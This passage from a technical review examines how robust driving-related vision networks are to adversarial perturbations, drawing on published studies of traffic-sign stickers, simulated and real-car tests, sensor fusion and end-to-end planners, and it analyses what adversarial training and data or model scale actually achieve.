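Multi-step training has a slower problem. After a certain point, the network keeps improving on attacked training images but gets worse on attacked images it has not seen. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, compared the lowest error under attack during training with the error at the end:

| Images and budget | Lowest robust error | Final robust error |
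|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

On CIFAR-10, robustness peaked shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. Continuing adversarial training past the peak wastes computation and makes the network less robust. Standard training rarely has this problem, so developers are used to training for as long as they can. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) found no decline in robustness when the attack budget was small.

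The simplest remedy is to test the network under attack on held-out images during training and keep the weights that do best. Rice and colleagues chose the best point using the test images, so their lowest errors slightly understate the true error. Their results still changed the ranking of published defences. Ordinary PGD training, stopped early, had a robust error of 43.2%, about the same as the 43.4% reported for TRADES. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%, so much of its apparent advantage over ordinary PGD training had come from early stopping.

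Rice and colleagues also tried penalising large weights, blanking out parts of images and blending pairs of images, but none of these did better than stopping training early. Adding unlabelled images did better at some points in training, but the results varied widely from one pass through the data to the next.

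## Is it the data or the model that makes larger systems harder to fool?

Vision models trained on more images are usually harder to fool, but they also tend to be larger and newer, so a simple comparison doesn't show how much the images contributed. A carmaker should spend its budget on recording more driving if the extra images make the model harder to fool, but on faster computers in the car if the network's size does, because a larger network takes more computation for every camera frame.

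Earlier comparisons had the same problem. The ADAPT predictor in *STEP* seemed robust because of its design, and the DINO detector that resisted transferred noise also had the largest backbone. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) attacked two models that take both images and text as input and found one more robust. It tentatively attributed the difference to both that model's architecture and its larger training dataset, but a comparison of only two models can't separate these effects.

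### Thirty-six models, two fits

Zimmerli and three colleagues at ETH Zurich tried to separate the two in September 2025. They compared 36 image classifiers trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, using ImageNet photographs altered in six ways:

- random shifts of hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- semi-transparent circles laid over the picture
- semi-transparent patterns of polygons
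- the object cut out and pasted onto a black or noisy background
- noise, blur, bad weather and digital damage
- paintings, sketches and other artistic versions of the same kinds of object

The study measures how well models cope with covered objects, bad weather and odd styles. None of these tests uses a model's gradients or was adjusted to fool a particular model, so they are easier to withstand than an optimised attack.

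Zimmerli and colleagues averaged each model's attack success rate over the six categories and fitted it to the number of training images $D$:

$$\text{success rate (\%)} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10} D$$

Tenfold more data goes with a success rate 3.16 points lower. They then added the number of parameters $N$:

$$\text{success rate (\%)} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10} D - 12.53\,\log_{10} N$$

In the second fit, the contribution of tenfold more data shrinks to 0.46 points, while tenfold more parameters contribute 12.53. For an increase from a million images to a billion, the first fit predicts a fall of 9.5 points, from 36.6% to 27.1%. The second predicts a fall of only 1.4 points if the network stays the same size, for example from 34.7% to 33.3% with 100 million parameters.

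### What the joint fit can separate

To make the joint fit, Zimmerli and colleagues took logarithms of data size and model size and applied principal component analysis. This rotates the axes so that one follows the direction in which the two sizes grow together and the other captures what is left. They fitted a linear function to the rotated values and converted it back. Because they kept both axes, this method gives the same answer as ordinary regression, so the rotation does not remove confounding. An ordinary regression on the paper's published tables reproduces both coefficients.

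The paper reports a correlation of 0.59 between data size and model size. Squaring this gives about a third, the share of variation the two have in common, so a good deal of independent variation remains for separating their effects. On the logarithmic scale used in the fit, the correlation calculated from the tables is slightly higher, at 0.65. Compared with no correlation, either figure widens the margin of error for each effect by only a quarter to a third.

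A bigger problem is that data size and model size together explain only about 29% of the differences in success rate among the models. The paper gives no margins of error for its two fits, but the same regression gives the data coefficient a standard error of about 1.6 points. The 95% range for the effect of tenfold more data runs from a fall of 3.7 points to a rise of 2.8, which includes both zero and the first fit's 3.16-point fall. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because many of the 36 models belong to the same few families. The benefit of model size is better supported, though its range is also wide, from about 3 to 22 points.

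The result is sensitive to one model, ViT-MAE, which had the highest attack success rate, 65.8%, and classified only 52% of unaltered photographs correctly. Without it, the benefit of tenfold more data in the first fit falls from 3.2 points to 2.2, and the joint fit shows a rise of 0.9 points.

The artistic pictures also have a large influence. A recalculation from the tables links tenfold more data to a fall of about 11 points on these pictures, but only 1.5 points on the average of the other five categories. Once model size is included, the average for those five rises slightly with more data, though the rise is well within the margin of error. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that huge web collections already contain drawings and paintings, so models trained on them have seen similar pictures before. That familiarity would do little to help a car's vision model resist a sticker attack.

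Parameter counts are also a rough measure of a vision network. The tables list CLIP's ViT-L at 428 million parameters and an ordinary ViT-L at 307 million, because CLIP models, which learn to match pictures to captions, have a second network for text. Some design choices change neither the parameter count nor the amount of training data. Of two ViT-L classifiers with the same number of parameters and training images, one divides the picture into squares 16 pixels wide and the other into squares 32 pixels wide. The attack success rate was 31.8% against the first and 39.7% against the second. By the first fit, making up that difference would take about three hundred times more data.

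### The same network with more images

Comparing models of the same design avoids some of these problems. Three pairs in the study come close to changing only the data:

| Network and data source | Training images | Success rate | Fall per tenfold more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION | 413 million → 2 billion | 41.9% → 40.2% | 2.5 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, MetaCLIP | 400 million → 2.5 billion | 27.1% → 24.3% | 3.5 points |
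| BEiTv2 base | 1.2 million → 14 million | 25.4% → 20.1% | 5.0 points |

All three gains are much closer to the first fit than to the joint one, so the joint fit may understate what data contribute. But there are only three pairs, with one trained model at each size. The gains are also uneven. For BEiTv2, the success rate on objects pasted over one noisy background fell from 61.1% to 23.9%, but the colour changes were as harmful as before. The smaller MetaCLIP model resisted two of the polygon patterns better than the larger one.

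How developers choose training images can matter as much as how many they use. One CLIP ViT-L/14 model was trained on two billion images filtered for quality. Random hue shifts fooled it 10.8% of the time, compared with 16.1% for the MetaCLIP model trained on 400 million images. But the most opaque circles fooled the filtered model more often, 87.7% of the time compared with 83.0%. Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the filter had removed pictures of partly covered objects. If so, a carmaker that discards frames in which a branch hides half a sign may be losing images that would help its model resist sticker attacks.

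### Curation against volume

The best model in the study was the largest version of DINOv2, an image model from Meta that is separate from the DINO detector. It learned from 142 million curated images without labels. SigLIP 2, with almost the same number of parameters, learned from 22 billion images, about 155 times as many. The average attack success rate was 10.3% against DINOv2 and 15.6% against SigLIP 2. DINOv2 did better in five of the six categories but much worse on the artistic pictures, where the success rate was 17.9% against DINOv2 and 4.0% against SigLIP 2.

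This is good evidence that a smaller dataset can produce a more robust model. It is weaker evidence that curation is the reason, because the two models also differ in how they learned. The same doubt applies to a separate fit for models trained on web-crawled images. Attacks on these models had a success rate about 6.6 points higher than attacks on other models with the same amount of data. According to the fitted lines, offsetting that difference would take about thirty times more images. But many of the web-crawled models are versions of CLIP, which had to match photographs to class names without training on ImageNet's labels.

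A controlled test of natural changes, such as sketches and unusual viewpoints, supports variety over volume. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, examined five possible causes of CLIP's good results on such images. They measured effective robustness, the accuracy a model keeps beyond what its ordinary accuracy would predict:

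$$\rho = \text{acc}_{\text{new}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{usual}})$$

The function $\beta$ comes from standard ImageNet models. If those with 75% accuracy on the usual photographs typically score 63% on new ones, a model that scores 75% on the usual photographs and 69% on the new ones has an effective robustness of 6 percentage points.

Fang and colleagues found the original captions for 463,622 ImageNet photographs and trained a CLIP model and an ordinary classifier on the same pictures. The two models followed roughly the same trend, which is evidence against captions as the cause of CLIP's robustness advantage. Earlier work they cite showed that removing training images at random lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness. They conclude that CLIP's advantage comes almost entirely from its more varied training images. A year later, *Distributionally Robust Classification on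 a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause an open question.

Architecture has an effect of its own. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared CLIP models of similar size that were pretrained with the same method. The vision transformers' outputs changed less than those of the ResNets, an older design, under all nine kinds of image editing.

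### Gradient attacks remove the advantage of size

In Zimmerli and colleagues' tests, attacks' average success rate against DINOv2 fell from 32.6% for the small version to 22.1% for the base version and 12.6% for the large one. But *Dithering Defense* (2026) attacked the same three sizes on image retrieval, using gradient methods with a budget of 3/255, and every undefended version's mAP dropped below 1.6%. *Beyond Classification* (2025) found a similar contrast in the small version, which was robust to blur, compression and greyscale but failed under plain PGD.

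The benefit of size in the 36-model study may therefore not hold against an attacker who has the model's weights. Any benefit of data may not hold either, since Carmon and colleagues found that training on half a million extra images gave a standard network no resistance to PGD. Zimmerli and colleagues list gradient attacks and object detection as future work.

### Training on the masks themselves

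The same study also kept the network fixed and changed what it trained on. Zimmerli and colleagues took a ResNet50, one of the weakest models in the comparison, and fine-tuned it for three passes through ImageNet with polygon masks over half of the images. They then tested it on ten easy classes with a denser and more opaque mask:

| Who classified the masked images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet50, original | 26.2% |
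| ResNet50, fine-tuned on masks | 87.2% |
| DINOv2 base | 86.5% |
| Six people, average | 93.3% |

The fine-tuned network matched DINOv2 with less than a third of the parameters and about a hundredth of the images. When the type of alteration is known, a small amount of the right training data can help more than a much larger model or dataset. Fine-tuning lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by three to five points.

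The protection carried over to masks with different numbers of sides, layers and shapes per row, and to masks turned by 45 degrees. On two masks with 5-sided and 20-sided polygons, the attack success rate stayed below 16% for every fine-tuned version, compared with 38.7% and 46.8% for the original model.

The benefit of training on masks did not carry over well to new colours. The version trained on one colour scheme did worse on a second, and adding the second scheme to training largely fixed that. All versions did worse on a third scheme that none had been trained on. The version trained on random masks in two colour schemes did best, beating the others by 18 points when both the shapes and the colours were new. A developer training against stickers would want to vary their colours at least as much as their shapes. Even that may not be enough, because these tests used fixed masks and an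 attacker could search for a colour that works.

### Traffic signs: separating the network from its dataset

Many papers on road signs attack a small network called LISA-CNN, trained on American signs, or a larger one called GTSRB-CNN, trained on German signs. A difference in how easily the two are fooled could come from either the network or the signs. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) trained both networks on both datasets, along with a third sign network, CNN-STN, and five general-purpose designs such as ResNet18.

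The attacks used each network's gradients and changed only the sign. An inconspicuous version looks like dirt or graffiti, while a visible version can use strong colours. The two networks that studies customarily test were unusually easy to fool, whereas two of the general-purpose networks, MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2, resisted both kinds of attack. All eight networks had a clean accuracy between 99.3% and 99.9% on the LISA data, so a developer could not have spotted the weakness from their ordinary results. Studies that test only the customary pair probably exaggerate how vulnerable sign classifiers are in general.

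Pavlitska and colleagues also printed the altered stop signs and moved a camera towards them, using the three sign networks. The table gives the share of attempts in which the network reported the attacker's chosen class:

| Network | LISA, inconspicuous | LISA, visible | GTSRB, inconspicuous | GTSRB, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% | 1.7% | 39.1% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 52.0% | 61.0% | 2.7% | 4.6% |
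| CNN-STN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The inconspicuous attack always fooled LISA-CNN when the model was trained on American signs (LISA), but almost never when it was trained on German signs (GTSRB). Pavlitska and colleagues believe the model trained on LISA was weaker because that dataset is smaller. They used 6,834 images from LISA and 51,839 from GTSRB.

However, GTSRB and LISA differ in more than size. GTSRB has 43 classes to LISA's 16, so there are more ways to misclassify an altered stop sign, and the table counts an attack as successful only if the network picks the class the attacker chose. A network that picked a different wrong class would look resistant. The CNN-STN results also contradict the explanation that more training images make a network harder to fool, because the visible attack always worked on the version trained on more images. The number of parameters does not predict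 the results either. GTSRB-CNN has about twenty times as many parameters as CNN-STN, but it was easier to fool in three of the four tests.

### The pictures can change robustness by themselves

Two datasets can have the same number of images and the same objects and still produce networks with very different robustness. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, showed this by editing CIFAR-10. They pushed each pixel value $x$, scaled from 0 to 1, towards black or white:

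$$\hat x = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p}$$

At $p=2$ the image is unchanged. At $p=16$, greys of 0.4 and 0.6 become 0.09 and 0.91. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can close nearly a third of the original gap, but less than a tenth of the new one. The objects remain easy to recognise.

Ding and colleagues trained the same network design afresh on each version and tested it on matching images:

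| Version of CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, standard training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softened ($p=1$) | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| Original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| $p=4$ | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| $p=16$ | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |

Robust accuracy nearly doubled between the original and the last version, while clean accuracy under standard training fell by only two points. Greater distance between the classes seems to be part of the reason, but it can't be the only one, because versions of the handwritten digits with equal distances between classes still differed in robustness.

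Just making the images brighter or darker also changed robust accuracy a good deal. Two fleets could therefore record the same streets with different exposure settings and get different robustness from the same training method. A difference like this could explain some of the gap between LISA and GTSRB.

Ding and colleagues also varied the width of the network on the original images. At a quarter of the base width, the base width and four times the base width, robust accuracy was 32%, 50% and 90% on training images, and 35%, 46% and 43% on new images. The widest network had therefore mostly memorised its training set. Adding training images, however, kept raising robust accuracy on new images. A larger network may therefore help only when it has enough data, but the joint formula from the 36-model study assumes that extra data help networks of every size equally.

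### An experiment on driving data

A study that could settle the question would use one detector architecture in two sizes and take all its images from a single large pool of recorded drives. From that pool, researchers would build four training sets:

| | One city, dry daylight | Twenty cities, all weather and light |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 frames | small, narrow | small, varied |
| 200,000 frames | large, narrow | large, varied |

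Video makes this practical, because sampling frames more often enlarges a dataset without adding new places. Given what Ding and colleagues found, every set should come from the same camera with the same exposure settings. Each detector should also get the same number of weight updates, because otherwise those with larger sets would also train for longer.

The researchers would train networks of two sizes on each of four datasets, using both standard and adversarial training. Repeating each combination three times would take 48 runs. They would then recompute noise and patch attacks against each trained detector, with full knowledge of its weights and training, on street scenes from cities that appear in none of the datasets.

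At the usual budgets, the detectors with standard training would probably all score close to zero, which would hide any differences. A better measure for the noise attacks is the smallest budget $\epsilon_{50}$ that makes a detector miss half of the pedestrians and signs it normally finds. The researchers could then fit

$$\log \epsilon_{50} = a + b\log D + c\log N + vV + g\,(\log D)(\log N)$$

where $V$ is 1 for the varied sets and 0 for the narrow ones. They would fit it separately for each kind of training, with $\log D$ and $\log N$ measured from their midpoints so that $b$ and $c$ describe average effects. For patches, the area needed to hide half of the objects could take the place of the budget.

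If $v$ is large and $b$ is close to zero, a carmaker should send its recording cars to new places instead of filming the same roads for longer. A large $c$ would favour spending on in-car computers that can run a bigger network. If $g$ is large and positive, more data and a bigger network are each worth more when the carmaker buys both.

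## Does a more robust network make a safer driving system?

Robust accuracy and mAP measure performance on individual images, but a car's camera records a stop sign many times as the car approaches, and the car only has to recognise the sign early enough to brake. In a complete driving system, a tracker also links detections from successive frames, other sensors may detect the same object, and a planner decides when to brake. These stages can correct a network's errors or turn a small error into a collision, so an improvement in robust accuracy may change the car's behaviour a great deal or not at all.

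*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives the tracker settings of Apollo, Baidu's driving software. Apollo starts tracking an object after four detections in a row and drops it after six misses in a row. If a sticker makes the detector miss a tracked sign in 95% of frames, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing the sign in all of the next six frames is $0.95^6$, or 74%. If adversarial training lowers the miss rate to 80%, that chance falls to 26%, and at a miss rate of 50% it is under 2%. Lowering the miss rate further, from 50% to 20%, would raise the per-frame detection rate by 30 points but barely change the chance that the tracker drops the sign in those six frames.

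### Stop signs in simulated driving

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested three published attacks that hide stop signs from detectors. They filmed printed copies of the altered signs from 45 metres down to 4 and measured how often four detectors found the sign in each distance range. A simulated car then drove towards a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour, while the simulator deleted detections at random to match the measured rates. The simulation was closed-loop, meaning the car's braking affected what it saw next.

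The attacks had average success rates of 5% to 71% against the detectors, but none of them made the car run a stop sign in the main tests. The 71% figure, for the RP2 attack on the YOLOv2 detector, also overstates the attack's effect. It averages nine distance ranges, and YOLOv2 never detected even the unaltered sign in the five farthest. An unaltered sign would have a "success rate" of 66% by the same calculation.

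The attacks mostly failed at the distances that matter for braking. A car with speed $v$ and deceleration $a$ needs a distance of

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 35 miles per hour, with hard braking of 6 metres per second squared, this is about 20 metres. Between 20 and 25 metres from the sign, YOLOv5 still found the altered version in 88% of frames, so the tracker picked it up in time.

If the car brakes more gently, at 3.4 metres per second squared, it needs 36 metres to stop. At 30 to 35 metres, YOLOv5 detected the altered sign in 4% of frames, compared with 52% for the unaltered one. With this gentler braking, the original attack made the car run the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings, and in 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. The paper's conclusion that earlier attacks had no effect on the whole system therefore depends on how hard the car brakes.

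The attacks became much more effective when Wang, Luo and colleagues designed them for the whole system. They optimised the stickers for the sizes at which the sign appears in the camera image between the first detection and the last chance to brake. They also weighted each size $s$ by $1/s^2$, because an approaching car records many more frames of the sign when it is small and distant than when it is large and close. In six combinations of detector and speed where the original attacks had never worked, the new stickers made the car run the sign in 72% of trials on average. A developer could apply the same idea to patch training by drawing most of the training patches at the sizes that matter for braking. Wang, Luo and colleagues mentioned adversarial training as a possible remedy but did not test it.

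Tracking protected pedestrians much less. An older attack used without redesign, a printed T-shirt that hides its wearer from detectors, caused collisions in 47% of runs. At 35 miles per hour, the collision rate was 60% to 100%, depending on the detector.

The simulation may also understate the danger from all these attacks. It deleted detections independently in each frame, but a real sticker looks almost the same from one frame to the next, so real misses probably come in long runs. At the same average miss rate, long runs are more likely than scattered misses to make a tracker drop an object.

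### Four cars on a car-park roof

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), by much of the same team, tested the three attacks on cars that people can buy. The team borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024 and drove them past altered stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. Because the manufacturers keep their software closed, the team computed the stickers using two public detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars' systems.

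Of 30 combinations of attack, public detector, car and sign, two fooled the car in all three runs and 28 never did. Both successes were against stop-sign recognition in the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the transfer tests reported by the attacks' inventors.

Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory is a major reason. Three of the four cars needed to see a sign for only one second, and still remembered it a minute after the team had hidden it. They forgot it only after driving past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed throughout the approach, but to create a false sign it has to succeed only once. Suppose the approach consists of $m$ periods, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and the attack succeeds in each with probability $x$. Then

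$$P(\text{sign hidden})=x^m,\qquad P(\text{false sign shown})=1-(1-x)^m$$

With $x=0.5$ and $m=5$, the attacker hides a sign 3% of the time but creates a false one 97% of the time. When the team applied this calculation to printed signs and a white-box attacker, RP2's success rate at hiding stop signs fell from 57% to 7%. Another attack, SIB, had an 88% chance of creating a false stop sign. For a car with this kind of memory, training the network not to report false signs may therefore be more useful than training it not to miss real ones.

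By the same formula, the low speed of the road tests probably made the attacks less likely to succeed. The team drove at 5 miles per hour for safety, so the last 50 metres took about 22 seconds. At 35 miles per hour, they would take about three. If a car needs one second to memorise a sign, an attack with a 90% chance of success in each second would hide the sign in 9% of approaches at 5 miles per hour and 71% at 35.

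Memory also can't explain all of the results, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that two attacks fooled had it. The cars' networks may have been too different from the public detectors for most stickers to transfer. Wang, Xie and colleagues don't attribute the cars' resistance to training data or adversarial training, and they had no way to examine either. We therefore can't tell from their tests whether any of these manufacturers uses adversarial training, or how well the cars would resist an attacker who had obtained the network.

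They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by five brands, although the team tested only one model from each of four of those brands. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving conditions. Both results can be right, since some products may be easier to fool than others.

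### Three steering networks and five attacks

Research on adversarial training for driving has mostly measured the network's output on recorded images. In their 2020 study of steering, Deng and colleagues retrained three networks (Epoch, Nvidia's DAVE-2 and VGG16) on Udacity's road footage with added adversarial examples. They made five new versions of each network, using examples from a different attack each time. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, before and after training on the same attack:

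| Attack | Epoch | DAVE-2 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | 59.2 → 39.3 | 31.8 → 12.0 | 16.2 → 5.8 |
| Optimised for each image | 91.2 → 90.3 | 99.3 → 90.3 | 95.8 → 100 |
| One optimised pattern for all images | 99.9 → 100 | 99.9 → 100 | 99.9 → 100 |
| Generative network, one pattern per image | 99.5 → 99.8 | 99.5 → 99.8 | 98.0 → 99.8 |
| Generative network, one pattern for all | 99.8 → 99.3 | 96.4 → 89.5 | 96.3 → 91.8 |

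Adversarial training helped substantially only against iterated FGSM, which was already the weakest attack. This was true whichever attack supplied the training examples. The other four attacks still succeeded at least 89% of the time against every retrained network. Steering error without an attack hardly changed, and for VGG16 it usually fell slightly.

These results are weak evidence against adversarial training in its usual form, because Deng and colleagues appear to have computed the training examples once instead of regenerating them as the network learned. The success rates near 100% suggest that the final test used new attacks.

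The study's other three defences also had weaknesses. Defensive distillation, which trains a new network to imitate the internal signals of the original, cut the success rate of iterated FGSM against Epoch from about 60% to 10% but did little against the attacks that used generative networks. Monitoring the car's graphics processor could reveal an attack that malware computes while the car drives, but applying a ready-made pattern added almost no load to detect. Feature squeezing compares the steering prediction for an image with the prediction for a simplified copy and raises an alarm if they differ. At its best setting, it caught 78% of attacks and raised false alarms on 5% of ordinary images, or one per second at 20 frames per second.

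Deng and colleagues recommend using several defences together, but they did not test a combination. They also did not test how the networks would steer a car. A steering error in one frame might have little effect if the next prediction corrects it, but a fixed pattern that shifts the steering in the same direction in every frame could take the car out of its lane.

### The distance to the vehicle ahead

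OpenPilot, a working driver-assistance system from comma.ai, uses a network called Supercombo to estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested defences on this network in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*. The attacks changed the part of each video frame that shows the vehicle ahead. The table gives the average change in the estimated distance, in metres, for vehicles less than 20 metres away. A positive number means the vehicle seems farther away than it did without the attack.

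| Defence | Random noise | FGSM | Auto-PGD | CAP-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 18.3 | 34.5 | 29.6 |
| Adversarial training on a mix of attacks | 0.3 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Median blurring | 0.0 | 17.6 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| Random resizing, padding or noise | 4.5 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Image repair with a diffusion model | −1.1 | 6.6 | 5.0 | 8.4 |

Auto-PGD is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and CAP-Attack updates a patch on the vehicle from frame to frame. Without a defence, Auto-PGD could make a car 15 metres ahead seem about 50 metres away. Adversarial training reduced that error by more than four fifths, to nearly six metres, which is one of its best results on a driving task. An error of that size could still matter when the car is only 15 metres ahead.

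Random resizing appears to work almost as well, but its error is about the same under every attack and under harmless noise, so the resizing itself probably causes most of the remaining error. At 60 to 80 metres, random resizing made the vehicle ahead seem 21 to 24 metres too close, which could cause needless braking. The diffusion model, a generative network that reconstructs a clean image, takes one to two seconds per frame, far too long for a moving car.

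Adversarial training also had one very bad result at long range. Under random noise, the network trained on mixed attacks estimated that vehicles 60 to 80 metres away were an average of 43 metres closer than they really were, although the same noise had moved the undefended network's estimate by only 0.1 metres. Chen and colleagues think that adversarial training improved performance at short range but worsened it at longer distances. But the three stronger attacks moved the trained network's estimate by no more than 1.5 metres at this range, so the 43-metre figure may be an isolated failure or a mistake. These averages can also hide errors, because an estimate 20 metres too long cancels one 20 metres too short.

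### When training made stop-sign detection worse

For stop signs, Chen and colleagues trained YOLOv8 detectors on 416 attacked photographs, using one attack or a mixture, and tested them on the others. The scores are mAP:

| Trained on | Random noise | FGSM | Auto-PGD | RP2 stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 70.5 | 72.7 | 95.1 | 89.0 |
| Random noise | – | 89.3 | 95.6 | 84.0 |
| FGSM | 94.5 | – | 95.1 | 87.8 |
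| Auto-PGD | 98.9 | 85.6 | – | 85.6 |
| RP2 stickers | 55.1 | 40.8 | 88.1 | – |
| A mixture of all four | 90.6 | 88.6 | 87.9 | 82.0 |

Training on stickers lowered the score under FGSM from 72.7 to 40.8. The detector found about as many signs as before, but it also reported many more false ones, which cut its precision from 90% to 67%. Under random noise, the sticker-trained detector also missed more signs.

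Every defended detector in the table that was tested against the sticker attack had a lower mAP than the undefended one, even the detector whose training mix included stickers. But that detector found 89% of the stickered signs, compared with 84% for the undefended one, with nearly the same precision. Its lower mAP must come from how it ranks detections at other confidence thresholds. A carmaker that cares most about missed stop signs might prefer it to the undefended detector.

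These tests are probably too easy. Random noise did far more damage to the undefended detector than Auto-PGD, which suggests that Auto-PGD was not working properly. Chen and colleagues also appear to have computed all the attacked images before retraining, so the high scores are weak evidence that the defended detector would withstand an attack designed against it. The distance results have the same weakness. Although OpenPilot can control a car, the study ran its network on recorded video, so its predictions did not affect the driving.

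### Cameras combined with LiDAR

A second sensor could catch what an attacked camera misses. Many automated cars carry LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, and some detectors combine LiDAR data with camera images. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) built such detectors from YOLOv4 and tested them on street scenes from Waymo and KITTI. One design merged the camera and LiDAR data at the input (early fusion), and another processed them separately and merged the results later (late fusion).

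Combining sensors helped without any adversarial training. On unaltered Waymo scenes, the camera-only detector scored 32.2 mAP and the LiDAR-only one 23.8, while early fusion scored 36.1 and late fusion 35.0. The combined detectors were also usually more robust when an attacker changed the data from one sensor.

Adversarial training on one sensor often undid this advantage. Training the early-fusion detector on attacks over the whole camera image reduced its score on clean data from 36.1 to 20.0. It also made the detector much less robust to LiDAR attacks and less robust to camera attacks, except very strong camera attacks that defeated every version. Training on LiDAR attacks usually weakened the detectors against camera attacks too, but by less.

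Wang, Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results to training against an unrealistically strong attacker. A detector trained to withstand changes to every pixel draws a box that is sure to contain the car but is too large to show where the car is. Training with changes only inside the boxes around cars did less harm. A late-fusion model trained this way on LiDAR attacks lost no robustness to camera attacks.

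They did not test why training on attacks against one sensor weakens a detector against attacks on the other, but plausibly the detector comes to rely more on the other sensor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector gives the camera and the LiDAR a weight of 0.5 each, and training on camera attacks changes the weights to 0.2 and 0.8. A camera attack of strength 1 then shifts the detector's output by 0.2 instead of 0.5, but a LiDAR attack of strength 1 shifts it by 0.8. The lower clean score probably matters too, since a detector that scores 20.0 without an attack will do worse under any mild attack than one that scores 36.1.

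Another possible cause is catastrophic overfitting, because the training used a single FGSM step from a random starting point. Repeating the experiment with multi-step attacks would show how much of the damage comes from using a single step.

Training on attacks against both sensors at once worked better, making early fusion slightly more robust to whole-image and whole-LiDAR attacks than it had been without a defence. Every version was still less robust to LiDAR changes confined to the boxes around cars. A carmaker that combines sensors should therefore repeat its tests on every sensor after hardening one of them.

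### Planners that choose a path directly

Newer end-to-end systems have fewer separate stages that could correct an error, because one trained model turns camera images into a planned path. Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues attacked four such planners in *Off the Rails* (June 2026): DiffusionDrive and three versions of GTRS. Each planner scores a fixed set of possible paths and chooses the one with the highest score, and no later step checks that the path is safe.

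The choice between paths makes the planner easy to disturb. If a safe path scores 0.51 and a dangerous one 0.49, an attacker only has to move the difference by slightly more than 0.02. Bouzidi and colleagues therefore optimised the image change to push the chosen path forward into traffic, sideways off the road, or into sudden braking. They compared this with attacks that distort the planner's internal image features or raise its training loss. All the attacks changed one camera view, and the budget for their own was 8/255. The table gives collision rates in per cent on NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded drives:

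| Planner | No attack | Distort features | Raise training loss | Push towards unsafe paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0 | 1.0 | 9.1 | 38.4 |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3 | 16.0 | 29.8 | 50.7 |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5 | 11.2 | 30.7 | 45.0 |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 25.8 |

Distorting the features had no effect on DiffusionDrive's collision rate, while an attack aimed at the path raised it to 38%. A test that only measures damage to the features would make this planner look safe. Adversarial training could also miss this weakness if its attacks only disturb the features. The main experiments did not test an adversarially trained planner, so they do not show whether training on unsafe paths would help.

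The attacker here must intercept the camera feed, and computing each image change took one to two seconds, which is too slow for live driving. NAVSIM also scores one planned path at a time, so the planner cannot correct itself in the next frame. A patch on other vehicles is a more practical attack. Bouzidi and colleagues simulated a single patch for every scene, scaled to half of the target vehicle's bounding box. It raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1.3% to 13.6% and GTRS-Aug's from 2.6% to 9.1%, but raised the other two planners' rates by only one or two percentage points.

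Bouzidi and colleagues suggest checking the chosen path for safety before the car follows it. Such a check could stop a dangerous choice even when the network remains vulnerable to attack, but it needs the positions of other vehicles. If these come from the same camera the planner uses, one attack could cause errors in both the planner and the check, so LiDAR or radar readings would make the check more useful.
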